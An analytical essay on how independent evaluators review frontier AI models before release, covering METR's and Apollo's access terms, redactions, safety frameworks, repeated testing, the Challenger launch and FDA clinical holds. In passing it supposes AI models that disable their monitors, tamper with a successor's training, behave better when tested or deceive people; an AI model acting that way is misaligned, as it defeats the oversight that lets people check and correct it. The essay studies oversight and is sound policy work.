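METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to the last condition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR researchers as they would with colleagues.

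On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a defined subject. METR, for instance, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access both sides have agreed on.

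| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six researchers, on a continuing basis | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Money | No payment for the autumn assessment, but free tokens | OpenAI provides tools and computing | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
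| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to delay a release | None known | None known | None known |

OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She said conversations with staff help outsiders find what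 they have missed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right about the facts, since the access goes well beyond what evaluators had before a typical launch, but Transluce says it is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

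Apollo has been blunter, saying its access was too limited for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding as a result.

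Even a reviewer willing to give a bad verdict may be unable to reach one without enough access. Suppose Apollo suspects that a model tries to disable its monitors, but the relevant records come from a part of training that Apollo can't see. If Apollo is honest, it will report that it could not settle the question, and OpenAI could release the model anyway. The more a developer restricts access, the less likely it is to face a firm verdict against it, even if every evaluator is honest.

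Still, Apollo and Transluce have publicly criticised or corrected the description of their access while depending on the same company for it. This is some evidence that dependence hasn't silenced them. It would be stronger evidence if they had already finished their work and been invited back.

### How access can end

An evaluator that developers don't fund can still lose access to their models. The British government funds the UK's AI Security Institute, so no developer can cut its budget, and the institute has usually tested leading models before release. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

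The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly writes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Neither company had responded to his questions by publication.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the companies were punishing the institute for its earlier findings, such as the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5. The pressure came from another government. The institute still lost its chance to test these models before launch, and it apparently had no way to insist. If an evaluator can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work, a developer that wanted to punish an evaluator could probably find a respectable reason for withdrawing access. Anthropic told a parliamentary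 committee in December that it greatly valued its work with the institute and looked forward to continuing it.

Evaluators also rely on the developer's employees being willing to help them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

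NPR does not give OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, so its account can't show that the company fired anyone for cooperating with evaluators. Koch (2026), however, in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presents the firings as evidence of the risks of self-regulation. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he has more experience of such disputes than most commentators, but he is an advocate for one side.

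An engineer who knows about a fault will probably think harder about mentioning it to a visiting evaluator if the last person who handled such visits lost his job, whatever the reason. The open letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

Apollo's agreement also lets it publish what it learns from employees in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if Apollo found the gap in the system's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and the records were outside the agreed access, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the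 company a say over evidence that outsiders can't get any other way.

### Permission to publish

The newer agreements protect an evaluator's conclusions better than its evidence. Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what was redacted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

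Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This right makes it harder for a company to hide a bad verdict completely. If Apollo thought a model was dangerous and OpenAI removed the evidence, Apollo could still tell the public that evidence was missing.

But a verdict without evidence is easier to ignore, as METR's assessment of Anthropic shows. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80 percent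 of the acceleration.

For this assessment, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one Anthropic described in October. METR had started work in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more serious, because readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did.

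The public part of the analysis shows how much room there is for judgement. On Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's explanations that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. An evaluator anxious to please could choose whichever figure the company preferred without writing anything false. METR published both, along with the range of results from other methods of analysis.

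A committee of the British parliament then tried to see the full report, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. On 4 December Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted version or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

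Byrne (2026), replying in a letter with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it to a committee in confidence. Anthropic had already let METR read the material without making it public, so a competitor's possible interest in it does not by itself rule out other confidential readers. A parliamentary committee may be less secure than Anthropic's offices, but evaluators won't face anything like the checks in Gujarat unless someone can repeat the measurement.

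Transluce has editorial control, but its terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a verdict kept a model from release, the finding against it would therefore stay secret, as under OpenAI's older contracts. The complete report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an independent oversight committee. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee directly. An adverse finding would thus reach people who have more influence over OpenAI than an evaluator does.

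OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the developer to fix problems before the assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable for a security flaw, since publishing it early could help attackers. But no evaluator is known to have the right to make a developer postpone a release until testing is finished.

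### The case for closeness

Evaluators have a good reason to accept some dependence on developers, because they can't find certain dangers from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

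METR's work at Anthropic supports this argument. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and a lot of other internal data, and it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though it was working inside the company, relied on it for access and had agreed to redactions.

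Anthropic may have minded this less than another developer would. Amodei had been publicly calling for AI companies to slow down, and the company cited the speed of AI progress as the reason, so evidence that progress was accelerating helped his case. A finding that Anthropic had concealed an incident, or that a model due out next week should not be released, would be a harder test of METR's independence.

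Another reply is that evaluators have a reason to be strict because they must protect their reputations. METR and Apollo are useful to developers largely because outsiders trust them, and a report that later proved too generous would damage that trust. Also, few organisations can do the work, so a developer that dropped METR after a bad report would have trouble replacing it without people noticing.

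The Gujarat experiment suggests that reputation isn't always enough. The auditors there had reputations too, but the plants that hired them had little reason to prefer an honest one. AI developers differ somewhat because they want governments, customers and the public to believe the results. But a reputation for accuracy depends on people eventually finding out who was right. Repeat measurements exposed pollution auditors' false readings. If METR misjudged evidence that Anthropic had redacted, outsiders might never find out, or, if the risk was a rare catastrophe, might find out only when it happened.

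Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that relying on trusted evaluators has a deeper problem, because the science of measuring whether AI could escape human control is too young to speak of "verifying" or "auditing". Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be, although competitors and attackers could then read it too.

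An easier step would be to have two evaluators examine the same evidence separately and publish where they disagree. The open letter's signatories want companies to embed several organisations, partly to make such disagreements visible. OpenAI has embedded four but given them mostly different subjects, so they will have few chances to check each other's work. No one outside the companies assigns evaluators to models.

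Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority an evaluator had there, even an honest one. Anthropic has compared its scheme to placing government inspectors inside the largest banks. Like METR's researchers, those inspectors work among the people they supervise, but they answer to a regulator and the bank can't remove them. The open letter's signatories ask for much of what makes such inspectors well informed, and for protection against retaliation, but none of their five conditions would let an evaluator delay a release.

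## How does an objection turn into "not yet"?

An objection tends to turn into "not yet" when nobody has agreed in advance what would make a system unacceptable, and the developer can fix the system and resubmit it. The developer also often decides when it has gathered enough evidence. A reviewer who still has doubts may then have to prove that the system is dangerous just days before launch. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

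### Release thresholds in safety frameworks

Many leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. In principle, reviewers can cite the limits it sets when they object to a release. For instance, a company might promise that if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, it would hold the model back until certain safeguards were ready.

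*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything new.

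The frameworks are vaguest about their danger thresholds, which a reviewer would need to be exact. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on dangerous abilities. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker, without explaining how much help is meaningful. OpenAI is more precise about models that speed up AI research. One of its thresholds is reached if, for several months, advances as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

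No company scored above 10 percent for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1 percent of the time. An evaluator who breaks a safeguard in six hours therefore has no published figure to compare that time with.

Companies also hedge their promises to wait. Four companies shared the top score, 50 percent, for committing to halt until safeguards are adequate. One of them, xAI, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta's commitment covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could answer an objection by pointing to a competitor's model with the same ability. The frameworks scored better for describing how the company decides whether to go ahead, with ten of the 12 getting at least 50 percent. In most of them, senior executives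 make the final decision.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious for such a young industry. But vague wording matters more now that some laws refer to the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

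A company can also rewrite its framework. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework with no such thresholds. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave double the 2020–24 rate as an example. It later removed the example and referred only to "historical rates". Early thresholds were partly guesswork, so the companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either.

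### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic explained its own change in much more detail. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

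One reason was competition. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That had not happened yet, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a board member's comment that the new policy lets the company respond flexibly instead of binding it in advance.

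Anthropic also had trouble telling whether its models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

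The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with careless competitors. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

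The change makes an outside reviewer's task harder. Under the earlier policy, a reviewer could sometimes point to a missing safeguard that the policy required. Now the reviewer has to argue that Anthropic's case for safety is too weak. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the case is strong enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally judge such arguments for the whole industry.

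An earlier revision had already turned one stopping point into a reason for more testing. Until October 2024, a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic then decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not require them. A model that reached that level would now only prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards.

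Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders saw the 2026 change as a broken commitment. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its models in some situations and to publish regular reports on their risks. The company was also open about the change and made it before reaching the levels it thought it could not manage alone. The change therefore doesn't justify the conclusion, which Mowshowitz says some people drew, that developers' safety promises are worthless. But reviewers can't rely much on a commitment that the developer can withdraw before it takes effect. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July, so the policy could easily change during a long assessment.

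### The arithmetic of repair and retest

Even an exact threshold is less effective if a developer can retry the test as often as it likes. Suppose a test misses a faulty system 20 percent of the time and always passes a sound one. When the test catches a fault, the developer has a 50 percent chance of repairing it before resubmitting the system.

Out of 100 faulty systems, 20 pass at the first attempt and 80 fail. Developers repair 40 of those 80 and resubmit the other 40 with the fault still there. In the second round, 8 of the 40 slip through, developers repair 16, and 16 come back again. If *F* is the share of faulty systems that eventually reach the public with their fault, then

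*F* = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5 × *F*)

which gives *F* = 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Developers repair the other two thirds, and the reviewer refuses none. The reviewer objected to 80 of the 100 systems at first, yet the final record shows 100 approvals.

If developers kept resubmitting faulty systems without repairing them, every one would eventually pass, after five attempts on average. A test that can miss a fault by chance will eventually miss it if the developer can repeat the test without limit.

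An obvious remedy is to cap the number of attempts and refuse any system that fails the last one:

| Attempts allowed | Released with the fault | Repaired and released | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| 3 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 67% | 0% |

The cap on attempts produces refusals, but it prevents few faulty releases unless it is very strict. Allowing only one attempt reduces faulty releases from 33 to 20 percent, but it also rules out every repair. A developer might also get around a cap by calling the next version a new system.

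Better testing helps more. If a system had to pass two independent tests in every round, only 4 percent of faulty systems would pass each round. The share eventually released with the fault would fall to about 8 percent, and the reviewer would still refuse none. So unlimited attempts can be fairly safe if the tests are good and developers really repair the faults.

The calculation assumes that the test is equally likely to miss the fault each time. If the reviewer repeats the same test, it may catch an unrepaired fault every time, and resubmitting would achieve nothing. But a developer who knows the test may fix only what it measures. If the chance of missing the fault rises from 20 percent to 40, then 80, then 100 over successive rounds, 47 percent of the faulty systems reach the public unrepaired. Reviewers can reduce this danger by using new tests in each round, but they need time to prepare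 them, and some evaluators get only a few days.

Repairs can also create new faults, which the calculation leaves out. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Under such a rule, a major repair could cancel a system's earlier passes on other tests, and the reviewer would have to repeat those tests too. Current practice can fall well short of this, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute that had broken the model's safeguards could check the final repair.

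### Stopping when the evidence is just enough

A developer that pays for the research can also choose when to stop it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this mathematically, with drug approval as the main application. A company wants a regulator to approve a product that is either good or bad. Neither knows which, but both start with the same estimate of the chance that it is good. The company pays for research, and the public results gradually move the estimate up or down.

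The company earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains if it approves a good product and loses if it approves a bad one. If the regulator rejects the product, both get nothing. For both, a gain is worth less the later it comes.

Suppose a bad product does four times as much harm as a good one does good. The regulator then breaks even on approval when the product has an 80 percent chance of being good. If the company can apply only once, and the regulator has to answer yes or no, the company continues its research until the estimated chance reaches 80 percent. It stops there because it can already get approval, and more research would cost money and might turn up bad news.

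The consequences are easiest to see when research is almost free and waiting has no downside. Suppose 40 of 100 products are good. The company gets 50 approved, all 40 good ones and 10 bad ones, so 80 percent of the approved products are good. The benefit from the good products equals the harm from the bad ones, so the regulator does no better than if it had rejected all 100, even though the company hid nothing and every approval was reasonable on the evidence.

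Henry and Ottaviani compare this with two arrangements that give the regulator more power. In one, the regulator can keep asking for more research and insists on a higher standard than 80 percent. But the company still decides when to give up, and a higher standard makes it give up sooner after disappointing results, even on some good products. A rejection in the model is a company abandoning its product, much as some researchers withdraw a study before an ethics board refuses it.

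In the other arrangement, the regulator commits to a standard before the research starts. It may choose one somewhat below what it would otherwise demand, to encourage the company to continue. Both sides do at least as well as when the regulator decides along the way. This is an argument for setting release thresholds in advance, even slightly lenient ones.

Who should have the most power depends on how expensive research is and how much delay matters. Henry and Ottaviani judge each arrangement by the combined gains of the company and the regulator, minus the cost of research. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, the regulator should set the standard, because it will then approve only good products. If research is expensive enough or delay matters enough, society does better when the company can stop early and demand a yes or no. A stricter regulator would cause companies to abandon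 too many good products, and it would ignore what the company loses by waiting.

Several of this result's assumptions fit AI poorly, which weakens it as an argument that AI reviews are too slow. The sum gives a company's profit the same weight as the public's losses. If a bad product could cause a catastrophe, the regulator would need to be nearly certain before approving it. The model also assumes that research results are public, but AI developers keep many of theirs confidential.

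More importantly, the regulator in the model can always refuse approval. Most AI evaluators are more like the council that the American Medical Association set up in 1905, which could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research. Doctors and patients decided whether to use it. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration much stronger powers in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, and strengthened them again in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster.

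### The night before the Challenger launch

Even people with the power to stop something may give way if they have to prove that it is dangerous. This happened on 27 January 1986 at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttles. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and NASA knew that a failure there could destroy the shuttle.

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a teleconference not launching below 53°F (12°C), according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. They had learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past some of the seals.

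NASA officials questioned the evidence. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. The engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked, though he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said the recommendation appalled him, but he also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto.

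The company asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When Thiokol rejoined the call, it described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart shortly after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

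Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not prove it. The managers had discussed further tests in which damaged O-rings had still sealed, but nobody had shown that the joints would work in the cold. Once Thiokol had to show that the boosters would fail, inconclusive data that had been a reason to wait became a reason to launch.

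The lack of an agreed temperature limit made this easier. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He thought the new criterion might delay the next launch until April. In a hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a witness responsible for checking temperatures confirmed that he had "red lines" for the shuttle's external fuel tank but none for the boosters.

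Late that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, a more senior official, about bad weather at sea, which might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. A written criterion covered this. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, because he thought it had been resolved at his own level and no criterion had been violated. The top officials in the launch chain never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

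In July 1985, after an O-ring had eroded, NASA had imposed a formal constraint that barred the shuttle from flying until someone dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

Mulloy and Mason remembered the evening differently from Boisjoly. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident since. The engineers' case also looks stronger in hindsight than it did that night. Mulloy had a point that a few hours before launch is a bad time to invent a safety limit, but that was also a reason to postpone and work one out.

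The burden of proof matters just as much for an AI model in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity. Ambiguous evidence delays the release if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if an evaluator has to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic says it responded to its uncertainty by adding the stricter safeguards. An outside evaluator without a veto would have had to persuade the company to add them.

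### When "not yet" is the right answer

The Thiokol engineers were asking for "not yet". They wanted NASA to wait for warmer weather, not to scrap the boosters or cancel the mission. NASA had postponed the launch earlier that day because of high crosswinds.

Defenders of cooperative review can fairly argue that many objections to AI systems concern problems that can be fixed, and that a permanent refusal makes little sense when the fix takes a day. Setting conditions for release can also produce safeguards that would otherwise have come later or not at all. To meet the terms of its earlier policy, Anthropic developed better filters for requests that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated the stricter set of protections that included them. Anthropic's own assessment is that the policy prompted this work, which is plausible because its staff had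 to finish it before they could launch certain models.

"Not yet" is the right answer when someone can say what repair or evidence would settle the objection, and the system stays unreleased until a reviewer has checked it. The engineers' request met the first condition because they had named a temperature, but the 1985 launch constraint failed the second because flights continued.

Waiting can also do harm, by keeping a useful medicine from patients or a security tool from people defending a hospital's computers. If the likely harm from a product is small and the developer can easily withdraw it, releasing it and repairing it later may be better than another round of tests. That reasoning doesn't work for a fault that could kill people before anyone has time to respond.

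"Not yet" is the wrong answer when the objection is to the system's purpose, because no repair could resolve it. It is also wrong when nobody can get the missing evidence in time. If a laboratory study finishes only after stronger models exist, its results will describe a model that the developer has already replaced. The evaluator then has to judge the new model without such evidence, and asking for another study would leave the decision to whoever sets the launch date.

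## Can a review be cooperative and still refuse?

A review can be cooperative and still refuse. Drug regulators advise companies for years while retaining the power to stop a trial or keep a medicine off the market. Most AI reviews involve similar advice but lack that power, though several proposals in the US Congress would change that.

### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of how to combine cooperation with enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argue that a regulator should start with persuasion, because it is cheap and because punishing a company willing to comply breeds resentment. If persuasion fails, the regulator climbs an "enforcement pyramid": a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence, and finally permanent loss of the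 licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator comes back down.

The theory builds on a game that the political scientist John Scholz described in 1984. A company can comply or evade, and a regulator can be flexible or strict. The numbers here are invented and show how well the company does in one round:

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3 | 1 |
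| Company evades | 4 | 2 |

In a single round, the company always does better by evading. But suppose the regulator starts out flexible, responds to each evasion by being strict in the next round, and becomes flexible again once the company complies. If the company evades once, it gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, when it complies under a strict regulator and gets 1 instead of 3. It will comply as long as it values the next round at least half as much as this one.

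If the regulator can't be strict, the right-hand column disappears, and the company gets 4 for evading and 3 for complying in every round. The theory therefore predicts that dialogue alone will fail, but only with companies that would rather not comply. A developer that fears for its reputation, or was going to fix the fault anyway, may follow advice that nobody can enforce, as Anthropic did when it retrained Claude Opus 4.

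A regulator needs milder sanctions as well as the power to close a company down. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that a regulator with only one drastic sanction can rarely use it, because nobody would accept closing a company over a modest breach, and companies know this. Suppose a repair costs a developer $3 million. A ban would cost it $100 million, but it thinks the regulator would impose one in only 1 case in 100. The expected cost of ignoring the regulator is then $1 million, so the developer skips the repair. If it instead expects a 50% chance of a $10 million fine, the expected cost is $5 million, and it makes the repair.

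The recall of Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example of an enforcement pyramid with no intermediate sanctions. When persuasion failed, American officials went straight to export controls. They had no fine or partial restriction designed for the purpose.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator used to cooperating would be captured. They proposed giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, along with the right to bring a case if the regulator failed to. This would be hard in AI at present, because most evaluators work under confidentiality terms that stop them from sharing what they see.

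Critics have found several weaknesses in the theory. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that climbing the pyramid may be a bad idea when the risk is catastrophic, since the harm could happen before the regulator gets past warnings. They also noted that companies break rules for different reasons. A developer that doesn't know how to stop its model from deceiving people won't learn how by paying a fine, although a fine might persuade it to wait. Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, objected that two companies guilty of the same breach can receive different punishments because one was more cooperative.

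The theory may also describe an ideal that regulators seldom follow. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition regulator, and in 2009 they reported little evidence that it responded in this tit-for-tat way. Regulators can therefore have a full set of sanctions and still not escalate to the harsher ones.

### The FDA's thirty days

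The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes fairly close to the model. A company that wants to test a new drug on people can discuss its plans with the agency before applying. It then submits its animal studies, manufacturing details and trial protocol, and waits 30 days. If the FDA says nothing, the trial may begin, provided an ethics board has approved it. To prevent the trial from starting, the FDA has to impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one that has started.

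Under federal regulations, the FDA can put a trial on hold if it exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the information given to them is misleading. The FDA can also impose a hold if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, such as when there are too few animal studies to justify the dose or doubts about the product's purity. It can hold a later trial if the design clearly can't answer the study's question.

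Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold. If that fails, it must explain the hold in writing. The company can then fix its plans and reply, and the FDA has 30 days to answer a complete reply. The hold stays in place if the agency is late, although a trial that was never put on hold can go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond in time. The agency can also impose a partial hold, such as allowing low doses but not high ones, which gives it an option between advice and a full stop.

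Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser of the FDA reported in 2016 that the agency's drug centre had put 125 of 1,410 new applications on hold in one year. That is 8.9 percent, slightly above the range for most ethics boards. The FDA presumably raised more objections than this, since companies can fix a problem before applying or during the 30-day review, and neither counts as a hold.

A hold often delays a project without ending it. In May 2018 the FDA stopped a planned trial of a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease because it had questions for the developers, CRISPR Therapeutics and Vertex. The companies answered the questions, and the FDA lifted the hold that October. In December 2023 it approved the treatment, now called Casgevy, as the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing. The hold delayed the companies by about four months, and only the FDA could decide that their answers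 were good enough, whereas OpenAI could make that decision itself about its repairs to GPT-5.5.

The FDA's power to hold a trial grew out of the thalidomide disaster. In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The law then allowed sales to begin after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety, and each request restarted the 60 days. Merrell withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey never had to issue a final refusal, so a count of the FDA's refusals would miss one of its most important decisions.

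But Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, which it could do without the FDA's permission. Some children in the United States were born with defects as a result. Congress closed this gap in 1962 by bringing trials under the FDA's control. It also required the agency's explicit approval before a drug could go on sale. A veto over AI releases would have a similar gap if it left developers free to use a dangerous model internally.

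### Advice and assessment at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency advises companies on how to design their studies and later assesses the results. Companies don't have to follow the advice, and following it doesn't guarantee approval. The agency's committee then recommends for or against the medicine, and the European Commission makes the decision. The company can't sell the medicine without that decision.

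In a study published in 2010, Jan Regnstrom and colleagues examined 188 applications from 2004 to 2007 and found that about 73 percent succeeded. The success rate was about 97 percent among companies that had sought advice and followed it, compared with about 30 percent among those that had sought advice and ignored it.

Early dialogue probably prevents some refusals by improving the evidence, but companies were not assigned at random to follow or ignore advice. A company with a promising drug and plenty of money can afford the larger trial the agency recommends, while one with a weaker drug and less money may risk a smaller trial. The agency may also find it awkward to reject a study it helped design.

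In 2017 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry out of concern that experts who had advised a company could later take a leading part in assessing its medicine. In 2019 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found no maladministration but suggested that the European Medicines Agency keep advising and assessing separate as far as possible, and publish more about the advice it gives. Complete separation is difficult because a rare disease may have only a few specialists in Europe.

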